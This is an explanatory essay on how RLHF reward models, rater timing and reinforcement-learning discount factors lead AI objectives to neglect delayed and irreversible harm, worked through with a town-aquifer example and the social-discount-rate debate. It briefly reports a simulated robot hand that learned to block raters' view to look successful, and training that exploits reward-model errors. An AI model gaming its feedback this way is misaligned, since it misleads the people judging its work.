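# Short-Horizon Preferences in AI Objectives and the Neglect of Long-Term and Irreversible Harm

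## Where short horizons enter an AI objective

An AI system's objective is the quantity that training or planning makes the system increase. This quantity is easy to write down for a chess program, but nobody knows how to write it down for an assistant that answers questions and gives advice. Developers therefore build the assistant's objective largely from human judgements, by showing people several answers and asking which is best. People make these judgements within minutes, but the advice may have effects for decades, including irreversible effects and effects on people who were never asked. An objective has a short horizon when it gives late effects less weight than early ones, or no weight at all.

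A short horizon can enter an AI objective at several points. Discussions of the problem often conflate them, even though fixing one usually doesn't fix the others.

### From preferences to a number

The standard way to turn people's judgements into an objective is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect human preferences between its responses and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. Finally, they optimise the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

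The preference data consist of comparisons: a prompt, two responses A and B, and a mark against the one that the rater preferred. The reward model gives each response a single number r, and the Bradley–Terry formula connects the numbers to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these probabilities match the choices people made.

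Only the difference between two reward scores matters, since adding the same constant to both changes nothing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) explains that this difference represents the log odds that a rater will prefer one response to the other. If nine raters in ten prefer response A, the difference is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, whether the question was about a font or a town's water supply. The scores reflect how reliably raters choose one response over another, so the stakes affect them only by changing the raters' choices.

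In the last step, the language model generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgements and strong optimisation exploits its errors.

In reinforcement learning, the return is the sum of the rewards an agent collects over an episode (one complete run of a task), with each reward weighted for delay: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . The discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay.

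### The aquifer, and four kinds of harm

Suppose a town asks an AI assistant whether to drain an aquifer that never refills. Draining it would add 10 units of welfare now but subtract 1 unit a year forever, starting in year 100. Today's residents would rate the answer "drain" highly.

Without discounting, the town's cumulative losses cancel its gain by the end of year 109 and keep growing without limit. But if nine in ten residents prefer "drain", the reward model learns to score it 2.2 higher than the alternative, and the loss affects the objective only through its influence on residents' preferences.

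The harm in this example has several properties at once, but ordinary cases often have just one. A loan with low payments that jump after two years causes a delayed harm, but the harm falls on the borrower, and refinancing may repair it.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the assistant Claude, argues that an assistant can cause cumulative harm by pulling people's beliefs, judgements or actions away from their own values. A single instance may seem innocuous, but repeated instances compound, and people may end up in circumstances that no longer fit what they care about. For example, someone might let an assistant write every difficult message to a partner. A rater who compares two drafts of one message doesn't see the many that follow.

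Intergenerational harm falls on people not yet born. A council that funds this summer's festival with an eighty-year loan causes this kind of harm, though later generations can eventually repay the debt. An irreversible harm is a loss that no later action can repair, or that can be repaired only with unacceptable sacrifice, as when an assistant with access to a computer deletes the only copy of a family's photographs. That loss is immediate and falls on a living user, so a harm can be irreversible without being delayed. The loss from the drained aquifer comes late, adds up year by year, falls on people not yet born, and cannot be reversed.

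### Four sources of short-sightedness

Human raters often judge an AI's output before its consequences appear. The feedback horizon is how much of those consequences the rater has seen when giving a rating. It is close to zero for a typical rating of a chatbot's answer, because the rater has little besides the text. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a spatial version of the problem. People judged flat pictures of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into the viewers' line of sight to the object instead of towards the object, because the two look alike in a flat picture. A rater who sees advice but never its later effects has a similarly limited view.

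When the feedback horizon is short, a rater can still try to predict an answer's later effects, and a conscientious one will. The rating then depends on a forecast, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that the assistant's own answer can influence that forecast. Training can therefore favour answers that make the future look good.

**Impatient raters.** A rater may know exactly what will happen and still prefer the early benefit. Part of this may be pure time preference, which means giving welfare less weight only because it comes later. The fitting procedure cannot filter out this tendency. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that reward learning commonly treats people as noisy maximisers, who choose an option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. The Bradley–Terry model applies this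 assumption to two options. Random slips average out over many comparisons, but systematic departures do not, and the reward model learns them as if they were what people value. The paper's examples of such biases include framing effects and loss aversion but not impatience, although the same reasoning applies to it.

Casper and colleagues note that raters paid a fixed sum per example have a reason to cut corners. Hurried raters make more mistakes, but those mistakes need not favour early benefits.

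**Discounting or short episodes in training.** The training algorithm can introduce a short horizon without any human failing. A discount factor below 1 shrinks later rewards, and ending an episode early removes whatever would have followed. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces RLHF's optimisation methods to control theory, where the designer can state the goal exactly. The practice of pooling many people's preferences into a reward came from elsewhere. This history is one reason to expect the discount factor to have little to do with the raters' attitude to time. An engineer may choose it to make learning stable without considering how patient anyone is.

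**Missing people.** Preference data come only from people available to give them. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey by Ouyang and colleagues, 14 were under 35 and none was 65 or older. Casper and colleagues class the choice of representative evaluators as a tractable problem, meaning that better methods could address it within RLHF. That seems right for age or nationality, but not for people born in 2090, whom no recruiter can reach. Living raters may care about future people and choose on their behalf, but how far they do so is an empirical question, and their concern protects future people less than a say of their own would. The data also record each rater's preferences only at the time they were given, and Lambert and colleagues observe that preferences drift.

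Any one of these four sources can lead a town to drain its aquifer when the other three are absent. A town whose residents care as much about year 100 as about today, with trustees to speak for later generations and planning software that does not discount, will still drain the aquifer if no one knows that it never refills. If everyone knows this but the residents and trustees are impatient, they may drain it knowingly. If everyone is informed and patient but the decision is left to software with a steep enough discount, the software will drain the aquifer against everyone's wishes, even if it has the correct reward for every year. Finally, if there is no discount but also no trustees, the residents may know the facts and be unwilling to sacrifice their own old age for a benefit today. But they will all be dead by year 100, so they have no reason to preserve the aquifer until then unless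 they care about their successors.

So none of the sources requires another, although in practice they often occur together. Fixing one also need not fix the others. For example, setting γ to 1 does not correct what a misinformed resident believes, and showing an accurate film of the town in year 100 does not give the unborn a vote.

Telling the causes apart afterwards is harder, because a vote for "drain" looks the same in the data whether the voter was misinformed, impatient or unlikely to live to see the consequences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a more extreme form of this difficulty, Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 argument that a bias towards simple explanations is not enough to rule out the hypothesis that people act to *minimise* the satisfaction of their preferences. Behaviour alone is not enough to establish motive, so a developer who wants to know why a reward model favours draining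 has to find out what the raters knew and how they weigh the present against the future.

### The 2022 recipe and training today

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that supplied the method for ChatGPT, shows why the distinctions matter. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and so produced between 6 and 36 comparisons at a time. In the reinforcement learning stage the model received a prompt, wrote a response, got a score from the reward model, and the episode ended. The appendix to Ouyang and colleagues' paper states that they applied no discount. (The symbol γ does appear in the paper's main objective, where it sets how much ordinary pretraining text to mix in. It has nothing to do with time.)

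Within the episode, the algorithm did not discount later rewards at all. Anything that happened after the response could affect the objective only through the labeler's guess about it. A longer episode would not have helped unless someone had come back later to score what followed. Impatient labelers could have made things worse, and this team, like any other, included no future people, but the limit imposed by the training method itself came from the timing of the rating. Lambert reports that γ is 1.0 in virtually all RLHF implementations, because the reward scores a whole response and there is no principled reason to give some of its words less credit than others. Discounting therefore explains little of chatbots' short-sightedness, at least for this kind of training.

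The project also ran into the forecasting problem. Labelers at first judged whether an output was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped the question because it took "too much speculation" about how people would eventually use the output. They replaced it with narrower criteria, such as whether a text contains violent or sexual content, which a labeler can often judge by reading it. While producing the training data, labelers also put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. That order would favor a town that wants to hear "drain" over the residents of year 150, because only the town is the user. The researchers reversed the order for their final evaluations.

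Training in 2025 and 2026 differs in ways that affect all four sources. RLHF is now one stage among several. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check replaces the reward model, such as a test of whether a mathematical answer is correct. For such tasks, the rater's forecast and impatience no longer affect the reward. But the check has its own feedback horizon. A test run when a program is finished can show that the program works today, but it provides little evidence about who will be able to maintain it in ten years.

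Developers also train models as agents that call tools, run code and browse the web over many steps. Lambert expects that discounting may become relevant again for these agents, since each step is a separate decision with different long-term consequences. Longer episodes include more of those consequences in the objective, but an episode still ends when the task does, so consequences a century later remain outside it.

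The other large change is the use of written principles. Sharma and colleagues report that training now often includes synthetic data generated from constitutions or model specifications, documents in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. Raters cannot include people who do not exist yet, and they give ratings before long-term results are known. Developers can address both limits with clauses that mention future people or ask for special caution before irreversible steps, if they choose to write such clauses and the rest of training does not counteract them. Other training may counteract them because human feedback still plays a central role, according to Sharma and colleagues, and most preference datasets capture short-term preferences.

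Surveys can measure how much weight living people give to the future and to their descendants. Training experiments can isolate how early ratings affect a model, though usually in simplified settings. Trials with users and records from deployed systems can show whether the effects reach real people, but only over months, not centuries. Tests of a finished model's time preferences can show how it trades early gains against late ones, but not which part of training is responsible.

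## What discount factors do in reinforcement learning

Discounting is the only one of the four sources of short-sightedness that a designer sets directly as a number, so its effect on a late harm is easy to calculate. The discounted return, Σ γ^t r_t, multiplies the reward r_t at step t by γ^t. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004%. Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, describe 0.99 as a common setting for simulated robots, yet their robot tasks last up to 2,000 steps.

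### The cap on permanent harm

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 20 steps at γ = 0.95. Rewards after the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight, and all later steps carry the other 37%. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, also measures the horizon by the number of steps that hold half the weight, which is about 69 steps at γ = 0.99 and 14 at γ = 0.95.

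Now suppose something breaks for good, so that the agent loses L at every step from step T onwards. The total cost is

γ^T L + γ^(T+1) L + γ^(T+2) L + … = γ^T L/(1−γ).

Since γ^T is at most 1, this discounted loss cannot exceed L/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, losing 1 unit per step forever, starting now, counts as much as losing 100 units once, now, so any immediate gain of more than 100 units would outweigh it. If the loss starts later, its weight halves with every 69 steps of delay, approximately.

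A discounting agent also barely distinguishes permanent harm from long-lasting harm. The discounted total of a loss that ends after N steps is a fraction 1 − γ^N of the total for an endless one, or 99.3% when γ = 0.99 and N = 500. The agent would give up only about 0.66 units today to make a permanent loss of 1 unit per step stop after 500 steps.

### The aquifer with yearly steps

An agent that drains a town's aquifer gains 10 units of reward now and loses 1 unit a year from year 100 onwards. With yearly steps and a discount factor of γ, the discounted loss is γ^100/(1−γ), and the agent drains the aquifer if this is less than 10. At γ = 0.99 the discounted loss is 36.6, so the agent preserves the aquifer. At γ = 0.95 it is about 0.12, so the agent drains it. An agent with γ = 0.95 would preserve the aquifer only if the loss were more than 84 units a year, over eight times the one-time gain.

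| γ per year | Effective horizon (years) | Weight of the loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.12 | drain |
| 0.98 | 50 | 6.6 | drain |
| 0.983 | 59 | 10.6 | preserve |
| 0.99 | 100 | 36.6 | preserve |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 905 | preserve |

The choice changes near γ = 0.983, a discount rate of about 1.7% a year. What happens to the aquifer therefore depends on a difference of one or two percentage points, the kind economists argue about when they propose social discount rates.

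An agent with γ = 0.99 preserves this aquifer, where the losses begin in year 100, but it would drain one where they began in year 230. Any agent with γ below 1 would do the same if the harm came late enough. Hutter makes the general point that every effective horizon is too short for some task. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

The result is also sensitive to small changes in γ. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) notes that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless reward by over 10%. The aquifer's losses are delayed as well as endless, so the same change increases their weight by about 23%.

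The effect of a discount factor (γ) depends on how long each step is. At 0.99 a day, a reward one year away keeps about 2.5% of its weight, and losses in year 100 have almost none. A designer who wants daily steps but a discount factor of 0.99 a year has to set γ to about 0.99997. For a robot that acts ten times a second, γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of ten seconds. Steps can also vary in length within one task. A language model agent may make one tool call that takes a second and another that starts an overnight job, and a fixed γ discounts both delays equally.

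### Why designers discount

Setting γ to 1 removes discounting, but the total reward can then be infinite if the rewards never end. A town with 5 units of welfare a year forever and a town with 6 both have an infinite total, so we can't rank them by their totals.

An agent with unlimited time may have no best plan, even when rewards are finite. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that can collect a single reward at any step. The reward at step k is k/(k+1), so it is 1/2 at step 1 and 2/3 at step 2. Without discounting, waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. With a discount factor γ, waiting is better only while γ(k+1)/(k+2) is greater than k/(k+1), which simplifies to (k+1)² < 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, the agent collects a reward of 0.9 at step 9.

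Discounting is correct if γ represents the actual probability of surviving each step. Lattimore and Hutter point out this interpretation, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) likewise lists unknown ending times among the reasons to discount. Under this interpretation, γ = 0.95 a year is a forecast that the town has a 5% chance of disappearing each year and about a 0.6% chance of reaching year 100. If that forecast were right, draining would be sensible. But choosing 0.95 because it makes training run more smoothly gives the designer no evidence for the forecast.

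Practitioners often discount rewards to make training smoother. A learning algorithm estimates the return from sample runs. Chance events accumulate over a long run, so returns vary widely and the algorithm needs many samples to estimate their mean. Li and colleagues ran the same policy 20 times from the same starting point. Without discounting, the variance of the return rose sharply with the length of the run, while at γ = 0.99 it stayed fairly low.

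Discounting can also protect an agent against its own errors in predicting the future. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish two discount factors that designers often treat as one. The evaluation discount factor defines how good a policy is, and the planner uses the guidance discount factor to find one. If the planner has to learn how the world works from limited data, planning with a guidance factor lower than the evaluation factor can produce a policy that scores better under the evaluation factor.

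The explanation is overfitting, in which a learner treats chance patterns in a small sample as real. At γ = 0, with the rewards known and no ties, only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward in every state can be optimal. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on where each action leads. For 10 states and 2 actions, Jiang and colleagues' theorem implies that the number of candidates eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With more candidates, the planner is more likely to pick one that looks good only because its model is wrong.

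Jiang and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss. With n samples of each action in each state, the loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no greater than

(γ_eval − γ)R_max / ((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)) + (2R_max/(1−γ)²) · √(ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n).

Here R_max is the largest reward in one step, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The term before the plus sign accounts for the loss from short-sightedness, which falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The term after it accounts for the loss from an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. An intermediate γ therefore tends to give the best guarantee, and the best γ rises with the amount of data. Jiang and colleagues saw this pattern in randomly generated decision problems, and *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes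 their result the same way.

With an evaluation factor of 0.99 and a guidance factor of 0.95, short-sightedness can reduce the return by as much as 80 R_max, where the maximum possible return is 100 R_max. Random problems rarely come near this worst case. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, each action could lead to five of the ten states, so an agent could nearly always return to an earlier state. The experiments are good evidence that discounting helps when data are scarce and mistakes are repairable, but they don't show whether it helps when mistakes are permanent.

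One argument for discounting is that planners often get forecasts for year 100 wrong. But γ shrinks a well-established harm by the same factor as a speculative one in the same year. Even if hydrologists are nearly certain that the aquifer will never refill, γ^100 stays the same. When someone can estimate the probabilities, weighting each outcome by its probability accounts for doubt about the forecast more precisely.

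Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, study how lowering γ affects temporal-difference learning. This method moves its estimate V(s) of a state's value towards r + γV(s′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. They prove that lowering the factor from γ_e to γ gives the same sequence of estimates as keeping γ_e and adding a penalty of λV(s)², with λ = (γ_e − γ)/(2γ), once the designer rescales the rewards and the learning rate. A lower γ therefore pulls every value estimate towards zero. In 1,000 random grid worlds with a true factor of 0.99, lowering γ significantly improved the estimates when data were scarce, and a standard penalty on large parameters improved them about as much.

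Leaving γ high and using the penalty instead may not protect the aquifer. Amit and colleagues also show that when the data cover a table of states evenly, the standard penalty is equivalent to a lower γ, apart from the rescaling. A designer who sets γ = 0.99 and then penalises large value estimates may therefore still give the system a short horizon.

### Experiments on long tasks

Li and colleagues tested whether long tasks need discounting. They trained simulated robots with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, at γ = 0.99, 0.9975 and 1. The robots had to visit 15 zones as fast as possible, visit 15 zones that each had a deadline, or match the colours of six zones. The real goal in every task was the undiscounted score, but training with lower discount factors still improved the final score on all three, especially the one with deadlines.

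The researchers then modified PPO to learn the variance of the return as well as its mean, and to make more cautious updates where the variance is high. With this change, training at γ = 1 matched or beat ordinary PPO with discounting, although it generally needed more experience to do so. Much of the benefit of a low γ had come from compensating for a weakness in the algorithm that a designer could fix directly.

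The low γ also led to worse performance on the task with deadlines. An episode ended as soon as any zone's deadline passed, so neglecting one zone could mean losing all later reward. On one hard layout, two zones were about to expire. The robots trained at γ = 0.99 always went to the nearest zone first, and most of them failed quickly. Every robot trained with the modified algorithm at γ = 1 went straight to the urgent zones. Over 500 runs, the robots trained at 0.99 had an average undiscounted score of 14.15, against 16.19 for the modified algorithm. They did better only on the discounted objective they were trained on, scoring 1.12 against 0.67 when rewards were discounted at 0.99.

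The researchers also trained robots with two policies, one that picked the next zone to visit and one that steered towards it. They trained both policies with PPO, but specified by hand that the first would choose between zones. These robots scored 21.95 on the deadline task. On colour matching they beat ordinary PPO under both ways of scoring, so something besides the discount factor must have held PPO back there.

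*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that values reducing its own uncertainty with one that plans only for reward, on problems where both can make observations before committing to an action. At γ = 0.9 they behaved identically on the two problems that call for several observations, because the benefit of observing came too late to affect their choices. At γ = 0.99 the planner that values information had a success rate 7 percentage points higher on a diagnosis problem and 22 points higher on a bandit problem (a choice among options with unknown payoffs), about the same advantage as without discounting. On the simplest problem γ made almost no difference. These are small artificial tasks, but a steep discount would also remove a town's reason to pay for a geological survey before it drills, because the survey's benefit comes later.

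These results support lower values of γ as a training aid when data are scarce or the algorithm is unstable, but none of them identifies a γ that is right in general. There may be a separate argument for low values, that an agent with a short horizon has less reason to accumulate power, but that argument doesn't depend on how well the agent learns.

### What other criteria do to the aquifer

One way to avoid choosing γ is to rank policies by their average reward per step over an endless future. Draining the aquifer lowers the town's long-run average by 1 unit a year, and the initial 10 units add nothing to that average because they are spread over infinitely many years. The agent therefore preserves the aquifer, and would do so even if draining it initially brought 10 million units.

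Average reward also ignores finite losses completely. Suppose the aquifer refilled after 10,000 years. The agent would be indifferent to a trade in which the town gained 10 units today and lost 1 unit a year for 9,900 years. Hutter calls the fact that no finite initial stretch affects the average both obvious and a problem. The long-run average also may not exist. If good and bad periods alternate and each lasts twice as long as the one before, the running average keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3.

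Hutter also proves that the average reward over ever longer periods and the discounted value per unit of weight from ever later starting dates converge to the same limit, provided both converge and the discount weights never rise. In the drained town, both limits are 1 unit a year lower. An agent with γ = 0.95 would therefore count the loss in full if it evaluated it in year 150, and it undervalues the harm only beforehand, when there is still time to prevent it.

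Blackwell optimality keeps the discount factor but removes the need to choose its value. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ from some threshold up to, but not including, 1. Preserving the aquifer is Blackwell optimal because it is the better choice at every γ above about 0.983. Unlike average reward, this criterion counts losses that last only a limited time. If the town lost 1 unit a year for only 20 years after draining, preserving would still be Blackwell optimal, because the undiscounted loss of 20 would exceed the gain of 10. If the loss lasted only five years, draining would be Blackwell optimal, because the total loss of 5 would be less than the gain.

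Blackwell-optimal policies always exist when there are finitely many states and actions, but finding one may require a γ very close to 1. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) remarks that a few states can greatly raise the required γ. If the town's losses began in year 1,000, for example, the required γ would rise to about 0.9966, even if every other decision in the town had consequences within a week. An infinite problem may have no Blackwell-optimal policy. The agent that collects k/(k+1) should stop at step 9 when γ is 0.99 and at step 99 when γ is 0.9999, and no stopping time stays optimal as γ approaches 1.

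Under both average reward and Blackwell optimality, a permanent loss outweighs any finite gain, however small the loss is. A permanent loss of a millionth of a unit a year would rule out draining, even if the 10 units would save lives today. Discounting prevents this by capping how much a permanent harm can count, although that cap looked like a defect.

Pitis instead asks what kind of discounting follows from rational preferences over prospects, each of which combines a starting state with a policy to follow from it. The preferences must satisfy seven axioms. Four come from standard expected utility theory (asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity), and the other three concern decisions over time. An agent should be indifferent between policies that produce the same course of events. It should rank plans for the next step the same way before and after it takes the current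 action. Changes to its policy after step n should matter less and less as n grows.

From these axioms Pitis derives the equation

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)],

where U(s, aΠ) is the utility of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π. The fixed γ has become Γ(s, a), which depends on the state and the action. It can even be greater than 1 in places, provided that discounting wins out in the long run.

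To show why a fixed γ isn't enough, Pitis imagines an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back. The low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and routes that jump between paths have their own utilities. These values don't seem irrational. Yet if a designer chooses rewards that fit the best plans, any fixed γ below 1 ranks two of the three paths in the wrong order.

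In the aquifer example, a designer could set the discount factor to 1 for the first hundred years and to 0.95 a year after that. The loss would then have a weight of 1/(1−0.95) = 20, and the agent would preserve the aquifer. With a factor of 0.95 throughout, the loss would have a weight of 0.12. Both schemes satisfy the axioms, so someone still has to decide how much weight to give year 100.

Pitis also proves that for any fixed γ below 1, some reward function makes the truly optimal policy optimal again. An agent with γ = 0.95 would preserve the aquifer if its reward function subtracted all the later losses at the moment of draining. But to write this reward function, the designer needs to know the utility of the best policy in every state, which means having already solved the problem. The reward function may also rank inferior policies wrongly, which matters because trained agents are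 rarely optimal.

### When an agent changes its mind

One advantage of exponential discounting, which uses a fixed γ, over many alternatives is that the passage of time alone never reverses a choice. For example, suppose a town can fell a forest in year 30 for 10 units, or let it grow until year 40 and fell it for 15. The two dates are always ten years apart, so waiting is better whenever 15γ^10 is greater than 10, however far away year 30 is.

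Hyperbolic discounting, by contrast, reverses the town's preference as time passes. Let the weight of a reward t years away be 1/(1+0.1t). Thirty years ahead, felling early is worth 10/4 = 2.5 and waiting is worth 15/5 = 3, so the town plans to wait. In year 30, felling is worth 10 and waiting is worth 15/2 = 7.5, so the town fells the forest. Its preference changes in year 20, without any new information. Felling can't be undone within the ten years, so the town's preference in year 30 determines the outcome.

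People also reverse their preferences as time passes. Lattimore and Hutter cite findings that many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. A reward model trained on these people's choices would learn different values depending on when they were asked. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives a method for estimating a person's discount function from their decisions. It also describes a case where changing one's preferences makes sense because the expected risk falls over time, so not every reversal is a mistake that training should remove.

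In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that, if weights depend only on the delay, exponential discounting is the only kind that avoids preference reversals. The comparison between two dates stays the same over time only if the ratio of their weights does, so each extra year of delay must multiply the weight by the same number, γ. Lattimore and Hutter extend this result to agents whose discounting changes with age. They show that such an agent is consistent in every environment exactly when its later weights are proportional to the weights it started with.

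Time-inconsistent discounting can lead an agent not just to abandon a plan but to put off a reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that gives full weight to the current step and the next one, and no weight to anything later. If collecting at step k earns a reward of k/(k+1), the agent always plans to wait one more step, because the reward will be slightly larger, and so it never collects anything. Game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead in this way. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble in games, presumably because few games have rewards that grow like this.

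An agent that knows it will change its mind can plan around it. Lattimore and Hutter model the agent's future selves as opponents in a game, each controlling one step, and prove that a stable policy exists, meaning that no single self would gain by departing from it. The town could predict in year 0 that it will fell the forest in year 30 and pay for a binding covenant against it, which would be worth up to 0.5 units to the town today. There can be more than one stable policy, though. The agent that looks two steps ahead has two, worth 1/2 and 2/3, and Lattimore and Hutter regard this lack of uniqueness as a reason to use consistent discounting in the first place.

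Algorithms for other kinds of discounting have to account for the passage of time. *Decoupling Time and Risk* reports that an earlier attempt to use hyperbolic discounting in deep reinforcement learning did not account for the need for time-dependent policies. The paper's time-consistent method reached high returns faster and outperformed the earlier one.

Hyperbolic discounting makes the town fell its forest early, but it also makes the town protect its aquifer. The weights 1/(1+0.1t) shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, so the discounted total of a permanent yearly loss has no cap. By year 290, the aquifer's discounted losses outweigh the 10 units, and they keep growing.

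Discounting can be consistent without being exponential if the weights depend on the date rather than the delay. Hutter recommends a weight of 1/(k(k+1)) for year k of an agent's life, which gives the agent a horizon roughly as long as its age. If the agent can drain the aquifer in year k and the losses start a hundred years later, the losses weigh k(k+1)/(k+100) relative to an immediate unit of gain. This first exceeds 10 at k = 37, so the agent would drain the aquifer at any age up to 36 and preserve it from 37 on. It would never disagree with its earlier plans.

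## Whether to discount the welfare of future generations

Economists have argued for about a century over the social discount rate, which is closely related to γ. It is the yearly rate at which a public decision reduces the weight of future costs and benefits. A government may use a positive rate because it expects later people to be richer, so an extra unit of income will benefit them less. It may also have a pure time preference, which discounts welfare itself. Published rates often combine both reasons in one number. An AI objective whose rewards already measure welfare needs only the part that discounts welfare.

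### The Ramsey rule

Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, starts from a planner who wants to maximise a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. In yearly steps, the sum is

V = Σ Δ(t) · N(t) · u(c(t)).

N(t) is the number of people alive in year t, c(t) is what each of them consumes, u gives the welfare a person gets from that consumption, and Δ(t) is the weight on welfare in that year. Consumption includes goods without a market price, such as clean air. The formula treats everyone alive in a given year as equally rich, and Greaves calls this simplification far from innocuous.

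Now suppose a town of constant size can give up k units of consumption today so that its residents in year t have 1 unit more. The sacrifice costs k·u′(c(0)) in welfare, where u′ is the welfare from one extra unit of consumption. The benefit, after weighting, is Δ(t)·u′(c(t)). The town should accept if k is less than

R(t) = Δ(t) · u′(c(t)) / u′(c(0)).

If the weight on welfare falls at a rate δ, then Δ(t) = e^(−δt). If consumption grows at a rate g, later residents are e^(gt) times as rich. How much less they gain from an extra unit depends on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the standard model u′(c) = c^(−η), so the ratio of the two u′ terms is e^(−ηgt). Multiplying gives R(t) = e^(−(δ+ηg)t), and the discount rate on consumption is therefore

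r = δ + ηg.

If consumption per person grows at g = 1.3% a year, people in a hundred years will be 3.7 times as rich as we are. Under the Ramsey rule, η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. With η = 1, an extra unit of consumption will add 27% as much to their welfare as it would to ours. With η = 2, it will add about 7% as much. Neither figure includes any pure time preference.

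### Stern, Nordhaus and the aquifer

The Stern Review, a 2007 report on climate change for the British government, used a discount rate of about 1.4% a year, from δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%. Greaves gives the economist William Nordhaus's rate as 5%, and attributes the disagreement between Nordhaus and Stern over how much to spend on climate change almost entirely to this difference. A rate of 5% could come from δ = 1%, η = 2 and g = 2%, for example.

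We can apply these rates to the aquifer if we treat its gains and losses as units of consumption. The formula for a delayed permanent loss then gives the following results, where the value of draining is 10.

| What the units measure | Yearly rate | Weight of the loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption, Stern's rate | 1.4% | 18 | preserve |
| Consumption, Stern's rate with η = 2 | 2.7% | 2.6 | drain |
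| Consumption, Nordhaus's rate | 5% | 0.16 | drain |
| Welfare, δ = 0.1% | 0.1% | 906 | preserve |
| Welfare, δ = 1% | 1% | 37 | preserve |

Moving from Stern's rate to Nordhaus's reverses the advice. But if the units are welfare, as in earlier versions of the example, only δ applies, and the town preserves the aquifer even at δ = 1%. A designer who copies a 5% social discount rate into an objective that already measures welfare would therefore wrongly give later people's suffering less weight because those people are richer.

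The second row shows that a planner with almost no pure time preference may still drain the aquifer. Greaves cites one estimate of η of 2 to 4, inferred from how people buy insurance, and another of about 1.3 to 1.4, inferred from British taxes in the late 1990s. If you think it would be neither better nor worse to take £40,000 from someone with £100,000 when only £10,000 of it reaches someone with £20,000, your η is about 1.2.

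A high η doesn't always favour the present, though. If draining the aquifer makes the town poorer, g may be negative, and ηg then raises the weight of later losses. A high η also gives extra weight to poor people in a rich future and to scenarios in which growth fails. The rule is designed for small changes to a given path of consumption, so it is less reliable when a decision would change the path itself.

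Some economists take the discount rate from markets instead. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal 2021) identifies market prices and intertemporal ethics as the two dominant approaches. The case for market rates is strongest when the town could invest. At a return of 5%, setting aside 0.16 units today would produce 21 units by year 100, enough to pay later residents 1 unit a year forever. Draining the aquifer and creating the fund could leave everyone better off if money can replace water and nobody withdraws from the fund for a century. But discounting the loss at 5% doesn't create the fund. Greaves separates the question of whether a project is better than consuming the money now from the question of whether it is better than another investment, and the market return can be used to answer only the second.

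### The case against pure time preference

Frank Ramsey, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), called it ethically indefensible to discount later enjoyments. The basic argument is impartiality. Curing someone's headache seems just as valuable in one year as in another, if everything else about the case is the same. But if welfare is discounted at 1% a year, one death today counts for as much as 145 deaths 500 years from now. At 5% a year, it counts for as much as 39 billion.

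In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argue that the usual reasons for discounting don't concern time itself. One such reason is uncertainty, which a planner can account for with probabilities instead of a discount rate.

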